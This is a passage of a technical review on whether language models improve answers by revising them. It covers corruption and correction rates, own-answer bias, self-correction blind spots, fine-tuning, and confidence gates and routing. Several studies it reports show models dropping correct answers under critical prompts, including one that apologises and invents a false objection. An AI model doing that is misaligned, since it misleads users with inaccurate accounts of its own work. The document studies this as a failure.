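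Some reported gains from self-correction came from a poor initial prompt. In the CommonGen-Hard writing task, the model has to write a text that includes a list of given concepts. With the prompts from an earlier paper, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%, but that paper's feedback prompt explained the task more fully than its initial prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions into the initial prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

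In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues turned these objections into two questions for the whole field, asking whether revision improves on the best first answer the model could have given and whether the final answer is better than what other methods produce. They found that self-correction works where reliable outside feedback is available, and that fine-tuning can teach it when there is plenty of training data. As *Cross-Context Review* (2026) summarises the survey, no earlier work had shown models correcting themselves successfully with only their own prompted feedback, except on tasks exceptionally well suited to self-correction.

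### Puzzles with answers that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues looked for such tasks in 2026. They tested five models on six benchmarks: the true-or-false logic puzzles described in the first section; BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks; multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge; and three word games.

Revision raised the average score in 31 of the 35 comparisons, and 19 of those gains were statistically significant. The largest gains were on the logic puzzles, where Mistral Large's score rose from 34.6% to 65.0%.

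The paper reports losses as shares of all problems. By that measure, revision spoiled at most 2.1% of the logic puzzles and up to 13.25% of the problems in BBEH and HLE. A model with few right answers has few to lose, however, so these shares hide how different the benchmarks are. Dividing each loss by the model's initial accuracy gives the corruption rate γ, and a similar division gives the correction rate c:

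| | Logic puzzles, accuracy | c | γ | HLE, accuracy | c | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% to 65.0% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 9.5% to 12.5% | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% to 82.9% | 0.58 | 0.01 | 16.5% to 23.5% | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% to 93.6% | 0.74 | 0 | 11.0% to 13.5% | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% to 92.7% | 0.68 | 0.01 | 13.5% to 20.0% | 0.17 | 0.63 |
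| Gemini Pro | 97.0% to 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 34.2% to 35.4% | 0.16 | 0.27 |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.)

On the puzzles, the models corrected at least half of their wrong answers and changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones, as one would expect if they were checking their answers.

On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 17 of its 22 right answers, but its accuracy still rose because it repaired 22 of its 178 wrong ones. The gain was not statistically significant. The share of wrong answers it repaired (c) was about 0.12, and the share of right answers it lost (γ) was about 0.77. These rates are not far from the 0.11 and 0.89 expected if it had ignored its first answers and tried again with the same 11% chance on every question. Only DeepSeek and Flash Lite improved significantly on HLE, and even their gains could have come from the extra reasoning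 in the written critique before the second attempt, rather than from judging the first answer.

This largely explains why the results of 2026 look so much better than those of 2023. The newer tests are harder, so most of the models start below their break-even accuracy. On the open-ended BBEH tasks, Mistral Large changed about a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones but still gained 8.6 points, because it started at 17.0%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, a study of 29 open-weight models, found that Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K despite changing 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones.

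The logic puzzles are the exception, since DeepSeek, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro all improved on initial scores that were already high. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other methods, so it is still unclear whether it was the best use of the extra computation. Voting would be a weak comparison because a puzzle can have many solutions, and the votes would be split among the correct ones. Writing several solutions and keeping one that passes a check would be a fairer comparison.

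Stav and colleagues tested whether ease of checking predicts the gain from self-correction across BBEH's many sub-tasks. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each sub-task on how easily its answers can be verified and how much reasoning it requires. The average gain correlated with verifiability at 0.65 and with reasoning intensity at 0.54. Sub-tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending a film, tended to show no gain or a loss.

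These correlations support the idea but don't rule out other explanations. The ratings come from language models, and when the five models are analysed separately, each correlation holds for only about half of them. Sub-tasks also differ in how many errors there are to repair, which affects the gain whether or not the answers are easy to check.

Running a program is an easy way to check it, but a model that only reads the program can't use that check. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own short Python programs without running them. All of them already passed their tests, and the model broke 28 (7.8%). When the prompt also included material on the same task from another model, Llama 3.2 broke 100.

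In the word games, there is often no single right answer that a model could lose by revising. In Stav and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one-word clues in Codenames and, on review, replaced its clue in about 99% of turns. Its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. No other model in the study did worse on this game after revision, so the drop seems specific to this model and game.

### Finding an error and repairing it

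A model that notices an error may also have to locate the faulty step before it can repair the solution. Tyen and colleagues (2024) attributed failed corrections mainly to this stage. Models struggled to find the faulty step but could often repair a solution once they were told where it was.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* measured the stages of self-correction separately on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Each model received its own wrong solutions. In one test it judged whether the solution was right, in another it tried to correct the solution, and in a third it tried again with a hint about where the error was, taken from its own attempt to locate the error.

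| | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 66.4% | 70.4% | 94.0% |
| Errors | 168 | 148 | 30 |
| Errors the model called wrong | 82% | 10% | 57% |
| Errors repaired without a hint | 27% | 29% | 17% |
| Errors repaired with its own hint | 15% | 13% | 27% |

Claude repaired 43 errors but recognised only 15 when asked whether each solution was correct. It therefore repaired at least 28 solutions that it had called correct in the other test. It probably fixed them by solving the problems again, which doesn't require finding the mistake first.

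GPT-3.5 detected 82% of the wrong solutions, but this is weak evidence of good judgement because the experiment included no right ones. A model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. Without right solutions, the experiment also couldn't measure the corruption rate (how often revision makes a right answer wrong), so it can't show whether revision would have raised accuracy.

The two weaker models did clearly worse with hints. DeepSeek repaired eight errors with a hint and five without, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that hints hurt all three models, although a difference of three could easily be chance. The weaker models' results don't contradict Tyen and colleagues, because a hint that points to the wrong step may well be worse than no hint.

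The paper's main claim is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which are harder to repair. This is an inference with thin support. DeepSeek repaired 5 of its 30 errors, and the 95% interval for its repair rate, 6% to 35%, includes the rates of both weaker models. The evidence on error types is even weaker, because each model classified its own errors and DeepSeek's percentages may rest on only nine cases. DeepSeek classified 44% of its errors as misread problems, 33% as faulty logic and 22% as miscalculation. These figures match four, three and two errors out of nine, but no whole number of errors out of 30 gives 44%.

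Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern. If five of the 500 reference answers were wrong, a model that solved those problems correctly would seem to have made five errors it could never repair. Those five would be 17% of DeepSeek's errors but only 3% of GPT-3.5's. To show that depth matters, the study would need people to label the errors by kind, and would then have to compare repair rates between kinds within one model. The results of Stav and colleagues don't suggest a general rule either, since the models with higher initial accuracy on the logic puzzles mostly repaired a larger share of their errors.

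### Is revision most useful at middling difficulty?

Easy problems leave little to repair, and a model can't repair its answers to problems that are far beyond it. Revision should therefore help most in between. A simple case shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model redoes every answer it flags as doubtful, and a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If it flags wrong answers with probability f and right ones with probability g, the expected change in accuracy on a problem with success rate s is

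(f − g) · s(1 − s)

The term s(1 − s) is 0.25 at a success rate of 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9. With f at 0.6 and g at 0.2, revision raises accuracy by 10 percentage points at a success rate of 0.5 and by 3.6 points at 0.1 or 0.9. If the model flags right answers more often than wrong ones, revision lowers accuracy, and the loss is also greatest at 0.5.

The peak moves towards harder problems if the second attempt is better than the first, for instance because a failed check shows what to change. That may be why the gain on the logic puzzles was largest for Mistral Large, which initially solved 34.6%, and steadily smaller for models with higher initial accuracy.

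On the multiple-choice half of BBEH, the gains rise and then fall:

| | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 27.8% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 42.0% | 84.0% |
| Change after revision (points) | −1.3 | −0.5 | +3.8 | +5.8 | +1.1 |

This fits the prediction, but each column shows a different model. Flash Lite may have gained the most because it is better at revising, rather than because the questions were moderately difficult for it.

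Reitich's GSM8K experiment on choosing between two answers, described in the previous section, used the same models throughout. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points in the group of problems that started at 77.7%, by 1.8 in the group at 71.4% and by 5.0 in the group at 62.7%, then fell slightly in the hardest group. The largest gain came roughly where expected, but it amounts to eight answers out of 161, and choosing between two answers isn't the same as revising one.

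The prediction is about a model's own success rate on each problem, but none of these studies sorts problems that way. Testing it would require estimating the success rates from separate attempts, not from the answers being revised. Otherwise, problems that the model happened to get right the first time would look easier than they are, and chance errors on the second attempt would look like harm from revision.

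### Attachment to a first answer

A model reviewing its work can usually see its first answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing that answer affects the model's decision to keep it. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then asked for a final answer, either showing the model its first choice or replacing it with a placeholder. In some versions, the second prompt also included advice from an invented second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy.

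Gemma never changed its answer when its first answer was visible and there was no advice. Across all the kinds of advice, it changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Showing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this added no new information. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also changed their answers less often when their first answers were visible.

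Gemma can overrule its earlier answer, rather than just copy it, when the error is obvious. In one test it had to choose the even number from a pair, which is much easier to check than a latitude, and the researchers sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the answer 74.5% of the time when shown the wrong one, compared with 8.8% when shown the right one.

Disagreement had the opposite effect. A perfectly rational judge that is 80% sure of an answer, and hears that a source with 70% accuracy disagrees, should lower its confidence to

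(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

and keep the answer. In general, it should switch only if its confidence is below the accuracy of the source. Kumaran and colleagues found the confidence level below which Gemma switched more than half the time, with its first answer hidden:

| Stated accuracy of the opposing advice | Rational threshold for switching | Gemma's threshold |
|---|---|---|
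| 50% (no better than chance) | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

On average, Gemma's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as it should have after disagreement, but only about 1.1 times as far after agreement. Gemma overreacted to disagreement even when its own answer was visible.

These two tendencies would make the model likely to keep wrong answers after a neutral request and to abandon right answers after a critical one. This matches the earlier results for Llama3-8B, which corrected few errors after the reassuring prompt and changed many right answers to wrong ones after the critical prompt.

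Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, tested how ten models of that time reacted to criticism on seven classification tasks. All ten became less accurate. When asked "Are you sure?", the models changed 27% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 8 points. When the question followed "I don't think so", they changed 57% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 23 points. A user who says "I don't think so" seems to offer evidence that the answer is wrong, so only the plain question comes close to testing intrinsic self-correction.

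All the models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, which shows some ability to tell them apart. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. But because 88% of its initial answers were right, it changed more right answers than wrong ones in total, and its accuracy fell by 6 points.

A model can also seem to prefer an original answer because that answer is listed first. In another of Reitich's tests, Qwen 2.5 chose among four answers written by Llama 3.2. When Llama's original answer was listed first, Qwen chose it 79% of the time. After Reitich shuffled the list, Qwen chose the original answer only 28% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance, but it chose whichever answer was listed first 68% of the time.

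### Errors that models miss in their own text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models miss errors in their own text that they would correct in someone else's. Tsui placed the same wrong answer or faulty solution either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, then let the model continue. The *blind spot* is the fraction by which the model's rate of reaching the right answer falls when the error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 21% of the time when it is in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.21/0.60 = 0.65.

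Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. It appeared even on questions so simple that the models must have known the answer. Claude Sonnet 4, which is well behind the models of late 2026, had a blind spot of 41.4%, so the effect isn't limited to small models.

Tsui deliberately inserted the errors instead of using mistakes the models had made. If a model corrects an inserted error in the user's message but not in its own output, lack of knowledge can't be the reason. The effect was much smaller for mistakes that the models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui moved these into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to correct the rest, or may have missed them for some other reason.

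The blind spot may also have a cause other than authorship. An error in the user's message comes before the model's turn starts, while an error in the model's reply comes partway through that turn. Tsui can't separate authorship from position and therefore describes the effect as one of conversational role. A request for a second attempt also starts a new turn, so the blind spot is more relevant to reflection within a response than to revision of a finished answer.

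*Cross-Context Review* argues from Tsui's results that a model should review its work in a fresh session, where the work looks like someone else's. The idea is easy to try, but the paper does not measure the blind spot. Tsui's figures for natural errors suggest the benefit would be modest.

There is some evidence that more capable models are no less biased towards their own output than weaker ones, and are sometimes more so. It comes from a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

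*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tests models on work that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six recent models tested in the November round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks the models relied on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work. This is the most recent evidence of own-answer bias and covers the strongest public models. But it comes from a few open-ended tasks, where a model that judges quality poorly could show the same preference without being biased towards its own work.

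### Training models to correct themselves

Training could improve a model's final answers by improving its first answers, its ability to tell which of them are wrong, or its ability to correct the wrong ones.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on a mixture of right and wrong first answers, as described in the previous section. The gain on BoolQ came from revision, not from better first answers. BoolQ questions are yes-or-no, so changing a wrong answer always corrects it, and the model must have made better decisions about which answers to change. This result doesn't show whether the same training would help on open questions, where a model that rejects a wrong answer must still find the right one.

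Laban and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on artificial conversations in which a user challenges the model's answer. This reduced the loss of accuracy after a challenge by 60%. However, a model can achieve that just by changing fewer answers, without getting better at judging which ones are wrong.

Tsui suspected that models miss their own errors because ordinary training data rarely shows anyone correcting a mistake. To test this, Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in public fine-tuning datasets. The typical example had none in the ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large sets of text from reasoning models. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

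Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% without any training. This suggests that the fine-tuning mainly made the models more likely to recheck their answers, rather than teaching them new ways to correct them. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Tsui also found a direction in the activations that separates errors in the user's message from errors in the model's reply. Shifting the activations along this direction made the models correct more errors in their own replies. Adding "Wait" seems to work largely through a different mechanism, so this direction can't be the whole explanation.

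Every test item in these comparisons contained an error, so reconsidering more often could only help. In normal use most answers may be right, and the earlier results with critical prompts show that a model can correct more errors and still lose accuracy overall by changing right answers to wrong ones. Showing that the fine-tuned models' judgement had improved would require the same test on right answers.

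Reinforcement learning can train models to revise their answers without examples of good corrections. Kumar and colleagues (2024) used it to teach models to correct themselves, but Tsui points out that this line of work does not establish what produces the improvement. Kang and colleagues' results on reflection, described earlier, offer one possible explanation for cases where the training rewards the final answer. In their two models, nearly all of the improvement came from better first answers rather than better self-correction.

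## Using the model's judgement to decide when to revise

A model that loses accuracy when it revises all its answers may still gain accuracy if it revises only some of them. After the model answers, the system estimates the chance that the answer is right, using a probe, the model's token probabilities or its stated confidence. Based on this estimate, the system keeps the answer, has the model revise it, draws more samples, or passes the problem to a stronger model.

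### What a gate can save and what it can add

A gate runs before the model revises its answer, so it saves the compute for every revision it blocks. An *acceptance rule* runs after the revision and selects either the original answer or the revised one. Suppose an answer and a revision each take one unit of compute, and a gate sends 300 of 1,000 problems for revision. The gated system uses 1,300 units. An acceptance rule uses 2,000, the same as revising everything, but it can use more information, such as whether the two answers agree.

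Some gates act even earlier. Zhu and colleagues base the decision on the model's activations at the end of the question, before it writes anything. *Reflective Confidence* (2025) describes a gate that acts during reasoning. When a running measure of confidence falls below a threshold, the system pauses the model, has it criticise and correct its partial reasoning, and then lets it continue reasoning.

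The most a gate can add is easy to work out. Let R be the share of all problems that revision would repair, and L the share it would spoil. A perfect gate revises every wrong answer and no right one, so it raises the initial accuracy p to p + R. Keeping everything gives p, and revising everything gives p + R − L. The perfect gate therefore beats the better of these two policies by

min(R, L)

A gate can improve accuracy most when revision both repairs and spoils many answers. In the earlier GSM8K example, GPT-4 Turbo repaired 1.5% of all problems and spoiled 3.0%, so a perfect gate would raise accuracy by 1.5 points over keeping every first answer. Llama3-8B repaired 13.0% and spoiled 5.9%, so a perfect gate would raise accuracy by 5.9 points over revising every answer. On the logic puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 spoiled nothing, so a gate could only save computation.

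### Gates for 29 open-weight models

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Tianzhu Zhang compared three policies for 29 open-weight models with up to 123 billion parameters. The policies were keeping the first answer, revising it, or using a gate to decide between the two. The benchmarks were BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of statements about correlations logically supports a causal claim. The gates were small classifiers trained on labelled examples to predict whether a revision would help or harm. They used only information from the first answer, such as its token probabilities, its length, how much more likely the model was to answer yes than no, and whether software could read the answer. Zhang then recorded the policy chosen for each model on each benchmark.

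| | BoolQ | GSM8K | Corr2Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 28 | 28 | 26 |
| Revising everything lowered accuracy | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| Models with a gate result | 25 | 28 | 25 |
| Gate beat both keeping and revising everything | 19 | 5 | 5 |
| Policy chosen: keep / revise / gate | 1 / 3 / 24 | 6 / 11 / 11 | 3 / 8 / 15 |
| Chosen policy did worse than keeping everything | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Median share of revision tokens saved | 56.5% | 30% | 2% |

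The gates did well on BoolQ and added little elsewhere. Four of the five wins on GSM8K were by a single problem out of 1,319. BoolQ suits gates because changing a wrong yes-or-no answer always corrects it. But for the same reason, a system with a good gate may not need revision on BoolQ. If more than half of the flagged answers are wrong, it could swap yes and no on all of them without running the model again. Zhang does not compare revision with this swap.

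Three results show how differently gates can turn out:

| | Keep everything | Revise everything | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

Gating helped Qwen2.5-7B the most. The revisions its gate allowed corrected 276 wrong answers and spoiled 106 right ones, for a net gain of 170, whereas revising every answer caused a net loss of 278. Gating also used 71% fewer revision tokens. It beat the better simple policy by 5.2 points, while the next-largest lead for any gate in the study was 2.1 points.

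For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of the improvement came from revision rather than the gate. The gate blocked 20 revisions that would have made a right answer wrong and 12 that would have corrected a wrong one, for a net gain of eight right answers. The starting accuracy of 17.4% is suspiciously low, since Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% for the older Llama3-8B on the same benchmark. Even Qwen2.5-72B started at only 40.9% in Zhang's tests. At least one of the GSM8K runs limited answers to 256 tokens, so some of the gain from revision may have come from giving the model more tokens to work through the problem.

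With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the gate seems to have missed a gain of 27.6 points, though that gain may have little to do with finding errors. Three other models started at exactly 84.77% on Corr2Cause, which suggests that they gave the same answer to every question, probably "no". If so, always answering "no" would score slightly higher than Qwen3-Coder-30B did after revision. The revision prompt included an instruction to correct the answer if the premises didn't justify it, which may have pushed the model towards "no".

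Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. Some older training scripts chose their thresholds on a validation split, and Zhang could not match every result to the settings that produced it or confirm that the training and test problems were separate. Any overlap would make the gates look better than they are. According to the records, the gate revised every answer in three cases, yet its accuracy differs from that of revising everything, when the two must be identical. The accuracies before and after unconditional revision are more reliable because they don't depend on the gates, although Zhang could recheck only two of the 82 against the original answers.

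### Little signal or little to gain

Chen and colleagues tested whether gates could help in 25 combinations of model and task, with models of 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. They left out apparent repairs and losses caused by unreadable answers. The two smallest models changed many answers, but no confidence signal separated their right answers from their wrong ones well enough for a gate to gain even one percentage point. The larger models had better signals but changed so few answers that a perfect gate could add little, at most 3.6 points at the upper end of the 95% intervals.

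Only Qwen3.5-9B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, looked promising. Even there, a gate using a signal fixed in advance added only 0.5 points on new problems, about a sixth of what a perfect gate would have added. The gate did not do significantly better than revising the same number of answers at random.

The researchers also tested revision on two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Revision raised measured accuracy by up to 27.5 points, but among problems where software could read both the original and revised answers, the net change was zero in all five tests. This suggests a gate would have had almost nothing to select. This evidence is weaker than the main results because four of the five tests had too many unreadable answers to meet the researchers' standard.

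### Revising only the answers that look wrong

Chen and colleagues' gates used token probabilities and the model's own judgements. Probes on the activations may give a better signal. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) built a gate that uses such a probe, LiLaVe, for Llama 3.1 8B. It takes activations from five layers at the last 16 tokens of the answer. A classifier made of decision trees scores each set of activations, and the average score is the estimated probability that the answer is right.

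LiLaVe ranked answers much better than the model did when asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 10:

| AUROC | Linear equations | MATH | GSM8K | Harder GSM8K variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiLaVe | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Token probabilities | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Revising every answer lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 points. Revising only the answers with low LiLaVe scores improved accuracy over no revision on all four test sets. The gains were clear on the linear equations and the harder GSM8K variant, and smaller on the other two.

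Revising every answer caused large losses partly because the prompt told the model that its solution contained mistakes and its answer was incorrect, whether or not this was true. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) names unbiased prompts as one of two conditions for successful self-correction, and this prompt is strongly biased. It makes more sense when a good gate selects the answers to revise, because most of those answers are wrong. The fair comparison for gated revision is therefore with no revision, and the gains over that baseline are smaller. Piotrowski and colleagues also chose the best threshold for each test set after seeing the results, so a threshold chosen in advance would probably do a little worse.

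Scoring answers with LiLaVe takes little computation. Once the activations were available, it scored 1,319 answers in about 3.4 seconds on a laptop, while a language-model verifier took nearly 20 minutes on a large graphics processor. These times exclude generating the answers. With generation included, Piotrowski and colleagues estimate that the whole system would be at most twice as fast. LiLaVe also needs about 1,000 problems with known answers for training, and extracting the activations can slow the model down.

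### Asking the model to be its own gate

The simplest way to let a model decide when to revise is to add an instruction to the prompt. In *Confidence Matters*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) told models to keep an answer if they were confident in it and otherwise to update it. They reported that this "If-or-Else" prompt consistently improved on the initial answers.

Critical prompts can pressure a model into finding fault with a correct answer. In one example, John has 20 playlists of 300 songs, each song is 10 hours long, and the model correctly answers 60,000 hours. When prompted to find problems with its answer, the model generates an apology and a claim that the songs are not 10 hours long. A prompt that lets the model keep its answer reduces this pressure.

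A model can be prompted to revise its answer only when it is not confident in it. If the second answer differs from the first, a third prompt asks the model for its best answer, which serves as a rule for accepting or rejecting the revision. It is unclear whether this method helps the model find its errors, because the model has to judge its own confidence, and stated confidence is often a poor guide. The method also saves little computation, because the model rereads every answer.

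Chen and colleagues ran the released prompts unchanged on two Qwen3.5 models, using 400 GSM8K problems, and did not reproduce the gain. Revision had almost no effect once they excluded problems with an unreadable answer. The original result was for a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI retired in September 2024, so this doesn't refute it, but it gives little reason to expect the prompt to help newer models.

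### Other uses of the same estimate

Zhu and colleagues used their estimate of difficulty to decide when to apply three methods. The model answered easy questions once. For hard ones, it either refined its answer over five rounds (Self-Refine), took a vote over ten answers, or chose the best of ten. On three sets of questions, two of them about images, their estimate gave higher accuracy than other ways of estimating difficulty, while using a similar number of tokens or fewer. Asking the model to judge a question's difficulty worked badly because it called most questions easy.

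These results support the difficulty estimate more than they support revision. They mainly compare ways of choosing the hard questions, and those questions also got written reasoning, while the easy ones got a direct answer. Part of the gain from refining may therefore come from the reasoning. The results also can't show whether refining beats voting, because refining used five rounds and voting used ten samples.

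*Routing* uses the estimate to choose which model answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five options, namely two models with 7 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort. For each problem, the router picks the option with the largest value of

(estimated chance of success) − λ × (expected cost)

where cost is on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much it matters. A router has an advantage over a model revising its own work, because a stronger model can often solve the problems that defeat a weaker one. It also doesn't pay for a first answer that it then throws away.

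| MATH | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect router | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The router matched the most accurate single option at 69% lower cost. But most of that saving doesn't require a probe, because medium effort alone costs 71% less than high effort and is only 0.6 points less accurate. Compared with medium effort, the router solved about 35 more problems out of 5,000 for 78 cents more. The result is more impressive when the router ignores cost (λ = 0). It was then more accurate than any single option and still cost a third less than high effort.

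Routing did not help on GSM8K, where the 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model reached 94.5% accuracy for $0.43 and the cheapest router setting with the same accuracy cost $0.47. On AIME 2025, a router matched the 93.3% accuracy of high effort at about 35% lower cost, but that contest has only 30 problems.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried a *cascade*, a simpler rule that sends a problem to a stronger model when the weaker one seems likely to fail. With the Qwen mathematics model and GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, this matched the stronger model's accuracy at 17% lower cost. This figure may be a better guide to what a probe adds than the 69% figure, because it compares the probe with using one sensibly chosen model throughout rather than the most expensive one.

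### Revising or sampling again at the same cost

Whether extra model calls are better used for revision or for more independent answers depends on how the model's errors are distributed. Suppose a gate selects problems that the model solves 40% of the time. Answering, reviewing and revising once takes three calls, which could instead produce three independent answers and a vote among them.

If the wrong answers are always different from each other, and the system picks at random when all three answers differ, voting is right 49.6% of the time. A revision that spoils 10% of right answers has to repair about 23% of wrong ones to match that. If the wrong answers are always the same, voting is right only 35.2% of the time, which is worse than keeping the first answer. The same revision would then beat voting even if it repaired nothing, because its accuracy would still be 36%.

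Gates select the problems a model tends to fail, and voting is most likely to give a wrong answer on those problems. Voting can therefore look better on a set of problems of mixed difficulty than it would on the selected problems alone.

It is still unknown whether revision works better than resampling when a model's first answer gets a low score, because there is little direct evidence. Huang and colleagues compared voting with debate, which is different from one model revising its own answer. Piotrowski and colleagues had a model give one answer, then draw more samples and vote only if LiLaVe gave that answer a low score. When the number of samples was small, this was more accurate than ordinary voting with the same number. They also tested revision triggered by low scores, but didn't compare it with their voting method at equal compute.

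A fair test would compare three methods on the same flagged problems: revising the first answer, taking a vote, and replacing the first answer with a fresh attempt. Each method would get the same number of tokens, including those the model reads. Revision also takes extra time, which token counts don't measure, because it has to wait for the first answer, while independent samples can run in parallel.

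Sometimes a method that uses even less compute is enough. Chen and colleagues took unreadable first answers, many of them cut off before the end, and had the model continue from the words "Therefore, my final answer is". For one small model on GSM8K, this produced the right answer in 63.5% of cases, compared with 19.2% for full revision. The short continuation did at least 80% as well as revision in six of the eight tests with reliable readings. Before starting a revision, a system should check whether the model has simply failed to state its answer.

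### Why gates fail

A gate based on confidence or output consistency won't trigger revision of a model's confident, consistent mistakes. On the linear equations, Piotrowski and colleagues found that Llama's confidence in its last few tokens was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. LiLaVe still reached an AUROC of 0.93 there, so some confident errors can be detected from the model's activations.

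Drawing more samples can also expose a verifier's errors. Piotrowski and colleagues found that choosing the sample with the highest LiLaVe score did worse than plain voting when there were many samples. They suggest that a larger set is more likely to include a wrong answer that the verifier scores highly.

A model may also flag an error that it can't fix. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model judged how pairs of sentences relate, then checked its answers and revised some of them. On pairs where neither sentence implies or contradicts the other, the model confirmed 54.7% of its right answers and 33.9% of its wrong ones, so it had some ability to tell them apart. Revision raised accuracy from 59.4% to 66.1%. But the model's stated confidence did not predict whether a correction would succeed.

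Thresholds and scores often fail to carry over to new tasks. The best LiLaVe threshold ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 across the four test sets. An engineer who used 0.81 where 0.41 was best would be telling the model that many of its right answers were wrong. The scores can also become worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. LiLaVe had an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH when trained on GSM8K, but only 0.53, close to chance, on linear equations when trained on MATH. Zhu and colleagues' estimator kept most of its accuracy when moved from science questions to general questions about images (0.89, against 0.94 when trained on the same set), but fell from 0.81 to 0.66 on a set of common-sense questions.

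A new task therefore usually needs new graded examples. Before building a gate, an engineer can have the model revise a few hundred of them to estimate R and L, and then check whether even a perfect gate would be worth building.
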